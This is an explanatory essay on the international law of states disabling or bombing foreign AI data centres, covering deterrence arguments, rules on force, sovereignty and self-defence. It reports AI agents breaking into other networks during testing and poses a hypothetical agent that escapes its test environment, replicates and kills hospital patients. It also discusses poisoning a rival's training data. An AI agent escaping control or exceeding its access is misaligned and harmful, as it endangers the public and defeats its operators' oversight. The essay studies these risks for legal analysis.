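# The international law of striking or shutting down dangerous AI systems in another country

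## The emergency, the possible actions and the basic rules

International law forbids a state to use force or exercise its authority on another state's territory without that state's consent or another legal ground. Governments wrote these rules with armies in mind, and lawyers have since argued over how they apply to armed groups and hackers. In the last few years, the question has also arisen whether a government may disable an AI system in another country without that country's consent if it believes that the system is about to cause a disaster and that diplomacy would take too long.

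The largest AI systems run in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips that can draw as much electricity as a city. A data centre has an operator, a power line and network cables, and a government could target any of them. Whether it may lawfully do so is harder to determine, because no treaty in force deals with dangerous AI systems abroad, no international court has ruled on one, and no government has openly attacked a foreign data centre because of what the AI inside it might do. (Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but as part of its conflict with the United States.) The answer therefore depends on the general rules on force, self-defence and state responsibility.

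The *acting state* is the state that disables, or wants to disable, AI infrastructure abroad. The *host state* is the state whose territory contains that infrastructure.

### Why the question is live

The best-known argument that states will do this comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who are respectively an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and a founder of the data company Scale AI. They describe a form of deterrence that would keep rival powers from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

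Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it, that state may be able to dominate all the others. If it loses control, the others may suffer along with it. Rivals have reason to fear both outcomes, so they will sabotage the project before it finishes, and a state that foresees the sabotage gains little by racing. The threat is credible, on this view, because a large AI project is much easier to damage than to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position.

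The parallel with nuclear deterrence breaks down over timing, which matters legally. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under mutual assured malfunction it threatens sabotage before any attack, when its rival has only been building an AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call this sabotage "preventive". In international law, *preventive self-defence* means using force against a danger that may become an attack later, and most states and scholars consider it unlawful.

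One can accept the argument as strategy and still consider the act illegal. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the argument as a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, and will therefore stop the rival by force, with cyberattacks on data centres or even strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. Even if this forecast is correct, it leaves open whether such force would be legal. The forecast could also be wrong, since the threatened powers might not grasp the stakes, might not discover the project in time, or might think they can still win the race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War and propose making AI infrastructure more resilient to remove the temptation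 to attack it.

The discussion in Washington became more concrete on 27 August 2026, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who was a national security official under President Obama. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that reaches human level across a wide variety of tasks. The executive summary recommends that US policymakers use a scenario exercise to rehearse how and when they might intervene to keep China from building AGI. It also recommends milder steps, such as diplomatic channels on AI, and does not mention strikes.

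In the press coverage, Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes on how a state that has fallen behind might sabotage the leading state's systems, by physical infiltration or by cyberattacks that "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Wilkins also quotes the remark that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, Stokes describes strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. Readers who knew the report only from a headline like The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) could easily have missed this warning.

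Stokes wants planning to start, including for strikes before China has AGI. At an online event in early September, he said that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. William Hartung, who analyses arms policy for the Project on Government Oversight, a non-profit in Washington, warned that strikes on Chinese data centres could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He said it would be "the height of recklessness" to strike them over uses that might never come about. Hartung was talking about prudence, but his second objection is close to a legal one, because the right of self-defence depends on an armed attack, and a guess about how someone will use a building falls far short of that.

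Stokes's summary also contains two points that weaken the case for striking. He does not think that AGI would automatically bring its owner geopolitical dominance, but the malfunction argument depends on rivals believing roughly that. He also warns that the stages of the race may blur together if AGI's arrival is neither discrete nor observable. A government might then be unable to tell whether its last chance to act had come or was still years off.

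Governments can also get the facts wrong. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The intelligence report described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false, but the US military had already hurriedly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

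The cross-border incidents of 2026 have been small. As Biddle also reports, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their software had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during routine internal testing. The OpenAI incidents involved AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a German website. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There are no reports of deaths, or of a hospital or power grid going down. These incidents fall far short of an emergency in which a government might consider disabling a data centre abroad, so testing the law requires hypothetical cases.

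### Three invented cases

In the *rival-project case*, the host state's defence ministry is training an AI system in a single large data centre, far from any border. The acting state's intelligence services expect the training to finish in 72 hours. They fear that the finished system could find ways into the networks that control the acting state's nuclear forces faster than anyone could close them. They also expect the ministry to copy the system to dozens of other sites within a day, after which no single operation could stop it. Most analysts hold this view with moderate confidence; a few expect a good but ordinary model. Nobody has attacked anything. The host government calls the project peaceful research, has refused both a pause and a visit by inspectors, and points out that the acting state has a similar project. About 300 people work at the site, and the gas plant that powers it also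 supplies a town of 60,000.

In the *runaway-system case*, a private company in the host state has lost control of an AI agent it built to test network security. Five days ago the agent copied itself from the company's test environment to other machines on the same campus, and the engineers have been unable to stop it. Over the past 36 hours it has broken into control systems in the acting state. Thirty hospitals have lost patient records and some of their equipment, two million people have no electricity, and 14 patients have died. Nobody at the company or in the host government ordered any of this.

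The company admits that it has lost control, but it refuses to cut the power to the whole campus because several thousand other businesses keep their data there. The host government has expressed regret and opened an investigation. It says that the police need a court order to go in, that the hearing is in four days, and that no foreign team may enter the country. The acting state's grid operator expects the rest of the national grid to fail in 18 hours.

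The *third-state case* is set six hours later in the same attack, with 12 hours left. Investigators have now found copies of the runaway system in a commercial data centre in another country, so shutting down the company's campus would no longer end the attack. The government of this third state knew nothing until the acting state told it that morning. It accepts the evidence and wants to help. But its technicians need two days to find the affected machines among some 40,000, and it will not switch off the whole building, because the country's emergency call system and most of its card payments run there. It has asked the acting state not to act on its own.

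The law on force developed around attacks by one government on another. The rival-project case involves another government, but that government has not attacked so far. In the runaway-system case people are dying, though no government set out to harm them. The third state has broken no duty and is doing what it can. All three cases make the acting state's position easier by assuming it knows fairly exactly how many hours remain. If Stokes is right about how hard AGI may be to observe, a real government in the rival-project case might have no such estimate.

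### What the acting state could do

The options run from mild to severe roughly as follows.

1. A request. The acting state asks the host government or the operator to switch the system off, and offers evidence and technical help. In all three cases it has already asked.
2. A covert intrusion. Spies or hackers get into the system to watch it or quietly spoil it. In the rival-project case they might corrupt the training data, so that the finished system performs badly and the ministry never learns why.
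3. A cyber shutdown. Hackers stop the machines remotely, by deleting the system, locking the operator out or disabling the cooling. Depending on the method, the operator can restart within hours or has to replace the chips.
4. Cutting power or cables. Cut network cables would keep the runaway system from reaching the acting state's hospitals while leaving every machine intact. They would do little in the rival-project case, because training inside one building can go on without an outside connection. Cutting the power there would stop the training, and might black out the town as well.
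5. An air strike. This destroys the chips and the building and probably kills some of the people inside. Nobody can reverse it.

The order is rough, since a cyber shutdown that ruins the chips of a whole campus may do more harm than cutting a cable that a crew can splice in a day. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar ladder. It begins with espionage and covert sabotage, moves to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, and ends with strikes on data centres and then wider hostilities. They think the strikes would probably be unnecessary.

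An intrusion into a well-guarded network can take months to prepare, whereas an air force can often hit a known building within hours. With 18 hours left, the acting state can use only the milder tools it already has ready. To prepare them, it may have to break into foreign data centres long before any emergency, and that earlier break-in needs its own legal basis.

### The basic rules

The starting point is Article 2(4) of the Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty to which nearly every state belongs. It forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The last clause makes it hard to argue that the ban excludes a quick raid that takes no land and topples no government.

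Article 2(4) prohibits the threat of force as well as its use. If bombing a data centre would be unlawful, so is threatening to bomb it. This poses a legal difficulty for mutual assured malfunction, which is supposed to work through that threat.

The Charter has two express exceptions to its ban on force. The first is force that the Security Council authorises. The Council has 15 member states, and any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a decision. The second is self-defence. Under Article 51, states keep their "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence", which they may exercise when an armed attack "occurs". "Collective" means that other states may help the victim if it asks them to. The right lasts until the Council "has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace and security". A state that relies on this right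 must immediately tell the Council what it has done, so it could hardly keep a sabotage operation secret.

Much of the dispute over striking first is about two words in Article 51 of the UN Charter. States that favour a wider right of self-defence stress "inherent", which suggests that the right is older than the Charter and kept its earlier scope, while states that favour a narrower one stress "occurs", which suggests that an attack must at least have begun. The strikes on nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran are the closest governments have come to debating this question over a feared technology.

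International law also includes custom. A customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, not just out of habit or convenience. Custom binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, and it fills gaps in the Charter. Article 51, for example, does not specify how much force a defender may use. The requirements that self-defence be necessary and proportionate come from custom. So do the rules that protect states from interference short of force, which matter for actions in the middle of the ladder. Custom develops from what states do and how other states react, so the first government to disable a foreign AI system would help shape the rule for later cases.

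The International Court of Justice is the UN's main court. Its 15 judges sit in The Hague and decide disputes between states, but only when both sides have accepted its authority. Its judgments bind only the states in the case, and companies cannot sue or be sued there. The Court also gives advisory opinions, which bind nobody, when the UN General Assembly or certain other bodies ask for them. Lawyers everywhere treat the Court's reasoning as the best evidence of what the law is. In 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, it held that the ban on force and the right of self-defence exist in customary international law as well as in the UN Charter. Much of the vocabulary for grading the use of force comes from that judgment.

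These rules determine whether a state may use force. Once fighting starts, a separate body of rules, the law of armed conflict, governs what each side may attack and how, regardless of whether starting the fighting was lawful.

A government accused of breaking the rules has two possible defences, with different consequences. The first is that it broke none. If the host state consented to the shutdown, the Security Council authorised it, or it was a valid act of self-defence, then the shutdown was lawful. The acting state owes the host state no apology and, as a rule, no compensation, and the host state may not lawfully retaliate. A state can also consent in advance, and a draft treaty on superintelligence tries to secure that consent before any emergency.

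A government can also concede that it breached a duty and plead an excuse. The main text on such excuses is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of the text as a statement of customary law. Article 25 sets out the plea of necessity, for a state that breaches a duty in order to avert a grave and imminent peril. Under Article 27, the duty revives once the peril has passed, and the question of compensation stays open. Someone who breaks down a neighbour's door to put out a fire is in a similar position. The rule against breaking down doors still stands, the excuse ends when the fire is out, and the neighbour may still want to be paid for the door.

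Under Article 26, no excuse of this kind covers the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot set aside by agreement. Lawyers agree that the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, and many would include the whole ban on force. If the whole ban is included, an acting state that bombed the company's campus in the runaway-system case cannot plead necessity and must show that it had a right to use force. A state that only locked the operator out of some servers may still be able to plead necessity, provided that the lockout did not itself amount to force.

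## Which ways of disabling foreign AI infrastructure count as force

Whether locking an operator out of its servers counts as force depends mainly on how the lockout affects the host state and its people. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the ban in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter covers any use of force, whatever the weapon. The law therefore treats a cyberattack the same way as an airstrike if it does the same damage.

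An act below the threshold of force may still break one of two other rules. The rule of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another in matters that state may decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. The duty to respect sovereignty forbids a state from acting on another's territory without consent, even if it coerces nobody. An air strike breaks all three rules unless the acting state has a legal ground for it, while a request to switch a system off breaks none if it carries no threat of force. Most of the disagreement is about actions between these two, especially cyber operations.

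### Bombs, power lines and cables

Bombing a data centre is a use of force, and no state or scholar seriously disputes this. US and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran days after Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). Inverarity (2026), in *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat*, argues that data centres and seabed cables need their own international legal framework. Article 2(4) already protects a data centre as it protects a bridge, though such a framework might add to that. Bombing an empty data centre at night would still be a use of force, even if nobody died.

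Blowing up the gas plant in the rival-project case would be force for the same reason, and the blackout in the town would make it more serious. It is less clear whether cutting a network cable would be force. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, classes acts that damage or destroy objects as "unambiguously uses of force" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2013). Read literally, that includes cutting a single cable. Some lawyers would exempt trivial harm, but they have not agreed on how much harm is trivial.

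### The scale-and-effects test

Most governments that have taken a detailed position on cyber operations decide whether one is a use of force by comparing its scale and effects with those of a conventional use of force. The International Court of Justice used the phrase "scale and effects" in its Nicaragua judgment to separate an armed attack, the graver form of force that permits self-defence, from lesser incidents. Michael Schmitt, who directed the work on the *Tallinn Manual*, explains in Articles of War's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds* how his experts borrowed it for the lower threshold of a use of force. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia commissioned the manual, whose first edition appeared in 2013 and is not binding. Australia, Canada, Estonia and Germany have since adopted versions of the test, and their statements carry more weight than the manual because states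 make customary international law.

The test works well where an operation kills people or wrecks equipment. Israel's example is hacking a railway's controls so that trains collide. For operations that do neither, Schmitt had proposed a list of factors in 1999:

- severity, or how bad the consequences are;
- immediacy, or how soon they follow;
- directness, or how short the chain is from the act to the harm;
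- invasiveness, or how far the operation reaches into protected systems;
- measurability, or how well anyone can establish the harm;
- presumptive legitimacy, or whether the law generally tolerates acts of that kind, as it does propaganda.

The experts later added other factors, including the operation's military character, state involvement and the nature of the target. The Dutch government, which endorses this approach, says the factors are indications and not binding criteria. Two governments could apply the same factors to the same shutdown and disagree on whether it was a use of force.

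Schmitt looked beyond physical damage because the Court in the Nicaragua case had treated arming and training guerrillas as force, though neither directly causes physical damage. There is a respectable argument against this view. CCDCOE's *Use of force*, a legal survey by the same NATO centre, points out that the drafters of the Charter rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force, and that many kinds of economic and political pressure do serious harm without falling under it.

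### Stuxnet

The nearest precedent for a cyber shutdown of a feared technology is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly built it to disrupt Iran's uranium enrichment. It reached computers at the Natanz plant that had no outside connection, changed the centrifuges' speed setting, and made everything look normal to the operators. It damaged about 1,000 centrifuges, according to *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper from the Australian Army Research Centre.

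Stuxnet is an easy case under the scale-and-effects test, since smashing 1,000 centrifuges with explosives would plainly be a use of force. The Washington Times reported that the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts unanimously considered Stuxnet an act of force. Yet apparently no state has called it one. In 2021, Brazil noted a general understanding that no state had ever accused another of violating the ban on force through a cyberattack.

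This silence is poor evidence that governments think such sabotage is lawful. A victim that says "force" in public may come under pressure to retaliate, and a government that carries out sabotage in secret is not claiming a right to do it. But the silence does mean that governments have endorsed the test only in the abstract. If the acting state in the rival-project case disabled the cooling and thousands of chips burned out, governments would have to apply the test to a real operation for the first time. They would probably call the operation force, because it so closely resembles Natanz.

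Stuxnet also spread to computers in countries it was not aimed at, though it did no damage there. The Australian paper argues that it would have been force against those countries too if it had done enough damage, because the ban does not depend on what the attacker intended. In the third-state case, suppose the acting state releases a program that searches for copies of the runaway system and destroys the machines holding them. If the program finds a copy in the third state's data centre and destroys equipment there, the acting state has used force against the third state, even if it did not intend to.

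### A shutdown that breaks nothing

A lockout leaves the hardware intact, but it can still do serious harm. Suppose that in the runaway-system case the acting state's hackers freeze every machine on the company's campus, and that one of the several thousand businesses using those machines is a hospital group that stores its patient records there. The operator can restore the service in three days.

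CCDCOE's *Cyber operations against medical facilities* considers a similar hypothetical case. Ransomware, which encrypts data until someone supplies a key, hits a country's public hospitals, which make up 30% of all its hospitals. Doctors cannot read patient data for three days, and two patients die on the way to private hospitals, though investigators cannot tell whether earlier admission would have saved them. CCDCOE thinks the operation is unlikely to count as a use of force because it does no direct physical damage, any link to the deaths is indirect, two deaths might fall below a minimum threshold even if the link were direct, and neither the target nor the setting is military.

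Some governments might disagree. Ireland said in 2023 that seriously impairing the functioning of critical infrastructure may be force even without physical damage. Norway gives the example of digital sabotage of power or telecommunications networks that severely disrupts the functioning of the state. France leaves the possibility open, and Italy calls the idea controversial. On the Irish or Norwegian view, freezing the whole building in the third-state case could well be force, because it would cut off a country's emergency call system and most of its card payments.

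Deaths that an operation causes indirectly probably also count. CCDCOE's survey reports an emerging consensus that the ban covers operations reasonably likely to cause death, and it counts indirect consequences. Australia likewise considers indirect effects that a state could reasonably expect. The third state has told the acting state what runs in that building, so the acting state knows beforehand that if hackers freeze those systems, somebody having a heart attack will probably be unable to reach an ambulance. The better view is that this is force, while freezing one rack of hospital records that staff can restore from a backup is not. No government has specified how many hours of outage, or how many deaths, separate the two.

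If the acting state argues for a narrow definition of force, that definition also applies to its own complaint. In the runaway-system case, it is protesting that hospitals lost data and a grid failed, and it has to judge the harm it does by the same standard as the harm it suffers.

### Coercion below the level of force

A shutdown that is not force may still be a prohibited intervention. Under the Nicaragua judgment, the act must be coercive and must concern something the target state may decide freely. Building AI for national defence seems to meet the second condition, as does deciding how the police enter a private company's premises. The dispute is over what counts as coercion, which international law does not define.

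Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts held that an act is coercive only if it is designed to force a state to do something, or refrain from something, against its will. A minority thought an act is also coercive if it takes away the state's control over the matter, and Australia's official position is close to theirs. The hospital ransomware operation was an intervention only on the minority's definition. It stopped the victim government from running its hospitals, but nobody was trying to change the government's policy.

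Openly shutting down the site in the rival-project case looks like intervention on either definition, because it imposes a pause that the host government has refused. In the runaway-system case, the acting state wants only to end an attack and does not object to the host's policies, so the majority's definition might not cover a narrow lockout. The minority's probably would, because the host government has decided to wait for a court order and the lockout overrides that decision. Intention matters for intervention, though not for force, so if the lockout accidentally disables an unrelated public service, that is not a separate intervention.

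### Poisoning the training data

Corn and Jensen (2023) make the strongest legal case for quiet sabotage in *"Attacking" Big Data*, a book chapter about how the United States might slow China's AI development. Gary Corn is a former chief legal adviser to US Cyber Command, and Eric Talbot Jensen is a law professor at Brigham Young University. Their main example is data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data.

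*Attacking Big Data*, a shorter version published in Articles of War, argues that data poisoning, like most cyber sabotage, is unlikely to amount to force. Whether it counts as intervention, in the paper's view, depends on the intended outcome. If the United States corrupts data to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative, that may be coercion, depending on where the data came from and how much it matters to the AI project, though a carefully designed operation might avoid being coercive. The paper finds no rule that makes cyber sabotage, any more than espionage, wrongful in itself. It concludes that international law would not rule such operations out, but does not recommend them.

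Their point about force is convincing at the moment of poisoning, when nothing has broken and nobody is hurt, but less so afterwards. Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, writes in *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (Articles of War, 2026) that poisoned data differs from classic sabotage because the harm comes late, can spread to civilian systems that share the data, and may be impossible to undo. If the ministry in the rival-project case later uses its spoiled system to direct air defences, and the system misidentifies an airliner, the effects are those of a weapon. The ban on force does not depend on intention, so the acting state might then be accused of using force, perhaps years after the operation. It could reply that the ministry's decision to deploy the system broke the chain of causation, and a host state might also find the poisoning hard to prove.

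The argument about intervention is weaker. The Australian paper concludes that Stuxnet was an unlawful intervention because it was meant to deprive Iran of the ability to run its enrichment programme, even if Iran did not know this was happening. The same reasoning would make it unlawful to poison a defence ministry's AI project so that it fails. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki 2026) argues instead that secretly corrupting training data does not deprive a government of its freedom to choose its policy, so the rule as the United Kingdom understands it would not apply. The disagreement is again about what coercion means. Corn and Jensen are right that some poisoning would fall outside the rule, but sabotage meant to make a government's own project fail is the least likely to.

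### Is sovereignty a rule of its own?

Corn and Jensen's shorter version covers force, then intervention, and concludes without addressing whether poisoning violates sovereignty. Many governments would say it does, because they treat sovereignty as a rule that a state can break without force or coercion, for example by flying a military aircraft through foreign airspace without permission. The dispute is about remote operations. If a state's agents enter the data centre and plant a device, they are acting on the host's territory without its consent, and the argument about cyberspace does not help them.

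The United Kingdom has maintained since a 2018 speech by its attorney general that there is no separate sovereignty rule for remote operations. In its view, a hacking operation is unlawful if it amounts to force or coercive intervention, or breaks some other specific rule, but not merely because it enters a foreign network. The US position is less clear. The Defense Department took a similar view in a 2017 memorandum, but the government later moved away from it and, in a 2021 statement, left open whether sovereignty is an independent rule.

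States that do accept the rule disagree about how much it forbids. France objects to any unauthorised penetration of its systems by another state. The African Union, with 55 member states, takes the same position on unauthorised access to infrastructure on a state's territory. Germany, Canada and the Netherlands follow the *Tallinn Manual*, under which a violation depends on physical damage, lost functionality, or interference with an inherently governmental function. New Zealand also says that not every intrusion is a violation.

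The legality of the milder actions depends on these differences. Hackers who only watch the ministry's training run violate sovereignty on the French and African view but break no rule on the British one. A lockout that stops the machines causes a loss of functionality, so nearly every state that accepts the rule would consider it a violation. Poisoning is harder to classify. Kurosaki notes that one could call a secretly corrupted model impaired from the start, but that nobody can demonstrate the impairment until it shows, which may take months or years. The French approach avoids this problem because it treats the entry itself as the violation.

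Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the French and African position, and that AI will speed this up. Britain and the United States now describe AI infrastructure as a strategic asset, but the legal positions that leave their own hackers free to act also give them little basis for objecting when others steal or poison their models. An acting state that relied on the British view in the rival-project case would have the same problem, because the host state could use the same reasoning to poison the acting state's own similar project.

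Kurosaki argues from the Nicaragua judgment that such a strict rule can be custom even though states hack each other constantly. A breach weakens a rule if the state responsible claims that its conduct is lawful, but not if it denies or hides the breach. This reasoning also weakens a historical argument in Corn and Jensen, who cite cases of peacetime sabotage, including doctored software that the United States passed to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s and that led to a pipeline disaster. Sabotage that governments kept secret is weak evidence of a right to commit it. The strict position is gaining support but is not yet settled law, because custom requires more than a count of official statements and Britain objects openly and consistently.

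### Data centres as critical infrastructure

The United Kingdom designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024. In the United States, a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has called for the same status for the whole AI sector, including data centres and the most advanced models (SC Media, *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure*, 2026). Under domestic law, designation mostly puts duties on operators, such as reducing risks and reporting incidents. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, which the blog EJIL: Talk! published in 2026, Tsvetelina van Benthem argues that designation may also affect how the international duty to respect sovereignty applies.

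She starts from the *Tallinn Manual*'s two grounds for finding a violation, infringement of a state's territorial integrity and interference with its inherently governmental functions. A designation should matter little on the first ground, since a ruined server is damage whatever its status. It could matter more on the second, as evidence that government depends on the building, although designating the building does not make hosting an online shop a governmental function. The target's status is also a factor in deciding whether an operation counts as force, and Norway and NATO both mention critical infrastructure in that context. A designation cannot settle whether there was a violation or a use of force, because any state could then expand other states' duties by decree. In the third-state case, the emergency call system would count heavily against a shutdown even if the government had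 never designated anything.

Van Benthem also notes that a state's defensive AI might interfere with another state's sovereignty without its operators' knowledge, and asks whether breaching the duty to respect sovereignty requires intent. The *Tallinn Manual*'s experts thought it did not. On their view, a state that let an AI agent carry out the shutdown would be responsible for the agent's violations of sovereignty, even unintended ones, wherever they occurred.

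The table applies these rules to each action, assuming that the acting state has no consent, Security Council authorisation or valid claim of self-defence. The rules on countermeasures may still excuse some breaches that fall short of force.

| Action | Ban on force | Non-intervention | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request without a threat | Settled: no breach | Settled: no breach | Settled: no breach |
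| Remote intrusion that only watches | Settled: no breach | Largely settled: no breach | Disputed: breach for France and the African Union, not for the United Kingdom |
| Poisoning training data | Probably no breach at the time; disputed if the system later causes physical harm | Disputed: depends on the aim and on the meaning of coercion | Disputed, even among states that accept the rule |
| Reversible lockout with little effect on others | Largely settled: no breach | Disputed, but likely a breach if it imposes a policy on the host | Breach for most states that accept the rule; the United Kingdom does not accept it |
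| Lockout that stops hospital or emergency services | Disputed: depends on how serious and foreseeable the harm is | Disputed: depends on the meaning of coercion | Breach for most states that accept the rule; the United Kingdom does not accept it |
| Cyber operation that destroys many chips | Breach under the accepted test, which no state has yet applied to a real case | Likely breach if aimed at a government project; otherwise disputed | Breach for states that accept the rule |
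| Physically cutting a network cable | Disputed if the damage is trivial | Disputed: depends on the aim | Settled: breach if done on the host's territory |
| Cutting the power | Settled if it destroys the plant; disputed for a remote blackout without damage or deaths | Likely breach if aimed at a government project; otherwise disputed | Settled if done on the host's territory; for a remote blackout, breach for most states that accept the rule |
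| Air strike | Settled: breach | Breach if it coerces the host, as force normally does | Settled: breach |

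## Whether a dangerous AI system amounts to an armed attack, and by whom

Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defence only against an armed attack, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice reserved that term for "the most grave forms of the use of force". A state that suffers a lesser unlawful use of force therefore may not respond with force. If a state bombs a data centre in another country, or shuts it down by means severe enough to count as force, it must justify this as self-defence against an armed attack unless it has the host's consent or the Security Council's authority. It may also have to show that a state was behind the attack, because the Court has never clearly accepted that an attack by a private actor is enough.

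### The threshold in the Nicaragua judgment

The Court drew this line in Nicaragua's case against the United States, which had mined Nicaraguan waters, attacked ports and oil installations, and armed the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The US government said it was defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica against Nicaragua, so the Court had to decide what counts as an armed attack. It held that a state commits one if it sends armed bands across a border and their operation has the scale and effects of an attack by regular troops, rather than those of "a mere frontier incident". Giving rebels weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack, though it may be an unlawful use of force or an intervention.

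This leaves a gap in which the victim of lesser force may take proportionate countermeasures but may not claim self-defence. The United States has long rejected the gap and holds that the right of self-defence can apply against any illegal use of force. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, repeated this position for cyber operations in a 2012 speech. Defenders of the US view say the gap benefits an aggressor who keeps each use of force small. Critics reply that it keeps border skirmishes from growing into wars, and most states and scholars side with the Court. The disagreement would matter if hackers disabled one hospital and two patients died. Even the US view does not help the acting state in the rival-project case, where the host has used no force.

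The International Court of Justice also looked at how the governments involved had behaved. El Salvador did not publicly call itself the victim of an armed attack until August 1984, more than two years after the US operations began. Costa Rica never did, and the United States did not report to the Security Council that it was acting in self-defence. The Court treated all this as evidence that the governments had not believed an armed attack was under way. It also held that another state may help the victim only if the victim has declared itself attacked and asked for help. In the runaway-system case, if the acting state wants an ally with better hackers to do the shutdown, it would have to say publicly that it is under armed attack. If it had spent the past 36 hours calling the events a crime or an accident, those statements would count against its claim.

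### Is building the system an attack?

Corn and Jensen defended data poisoning, but they conclude in Articles of War that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, or even to a use of force. They add that in most cases it is not a prohibited intervention either, which would rule out countermeasures on that ground. The Nicaragua judgment supports their general point, because the Court said that international law limits a state's armaments only where the state has accepted a limit. Nothing in current law makes an exception for AI systems, even ones that frighten other states.

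The best reply starts from what the system might do once it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect capable states to threaten sabotage against AI projects that they see as "imminent threats to their survival". Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. Building on this, a lawyer for the acting state could argue that the law can wait for a decision to use an ordinary weapon, because the weapon does nothing until somebody makes that decision. The ministry's system, however, might break into the acting state's nuclear command networks within hours of completion, and the acting state would have no means left to defend itself by the time anyone could prove an armed attack.

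This argument is serious, but it covers several different outcomes. If the system disabled the networks that control nuclear missiles, many governments would probably call that an armed attack, even if nobody died. If the host instead used the system to get richer, invent better weapons and dictate terms, it might dominate the acting state without using any force, and Article 51 does not protect a state's power relative to others. The system might also enter the nuclear networks and remain there without disabling them. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, argues that placing software with attack capabilities in another state's networks is not a use of force, however large the intrusion, though it may be an unlawful threat of force. On that view, which a nuclear power seems very unlikely to accept, the host could threaten to disable the acting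 state's arsenal without having committed an armed attack.

The reply shows, at most, that the host could later use a finished system for an armed attack, not that training the system is itself an armed attack. The acting state has to argue instead that an attack is imminent, and its own intelligence makes that difficult. Most of its analysts hold their view with only moderate confidence, and the ministry would still have to decide to use the system, unless the system acted without orders.

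### Harm on the scale of an attack

In the runaway-system case, the harm has already happened. Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* gives examples of attacks that most states agree would trigger self-defence, including cyber operations that kill a number of people or significantly damage property. The 14 deaths fit that description. If a foreign army's hackers had caused them and the blackout, most governments would probably call it an armed attack.

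The host could object that the patients' deaths don't count towards scale because they were indirect, but the *Tallinn Manual* counts all reasonably foreseeable effects towards an armed attack, and deaths are a foreseeable result of disabling hospitals. The host could also object that each intrusion was small. In the Nicaragua case, the Court considered whether several incursions might amount to an armed attack "singly or collectively", which suggests that a state may add up related incidents, though the Court did not settle the point.

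The lack of intent is a harder obstacle to treating the harm as an armed attack. In a 2011 reply to the UN, available on the Cyber Policy Portal, the United States said that governments might disagree about whether an armed attack has occurred if the actor and motive are unknown and the effects do not directly cause substantial death or physical destruction. In the runaway-system case, investigators know where the attack comes from, but there may be no motive.

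### Does the ban on force require intention?

Buchan, a law professor at the University of Reading, has written the most detailed treatment of this problem for AI. He asks whether a state breaches Article 2(4) when an AI system that it deployed does violent damage that nobody intended. Most writers on the use of force require some intention, and he separates three versions of that requirement:

- Specific intent: the state must mean to hit the target that it hits. If its drone strikes the wrong building in the right country, there is no breach.
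- Hostile intent: the state must mean to use force against that particular country. Striking the wrong building is a breach, but a missile that strays into a neighbouring country is not.
- General intent: the state must mean to use force against somebody. The stray missile is now a breach, but a missile launched by a technical fault is not.

Most writers who have examined the question require hostile intent. Their most common example is the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, when the pilots had an outdated map. China protested that the bombing violated its sovereignty but did not cite the ban on force. These writers infer that the ban did not apply because the United States had not intended to use force against China.

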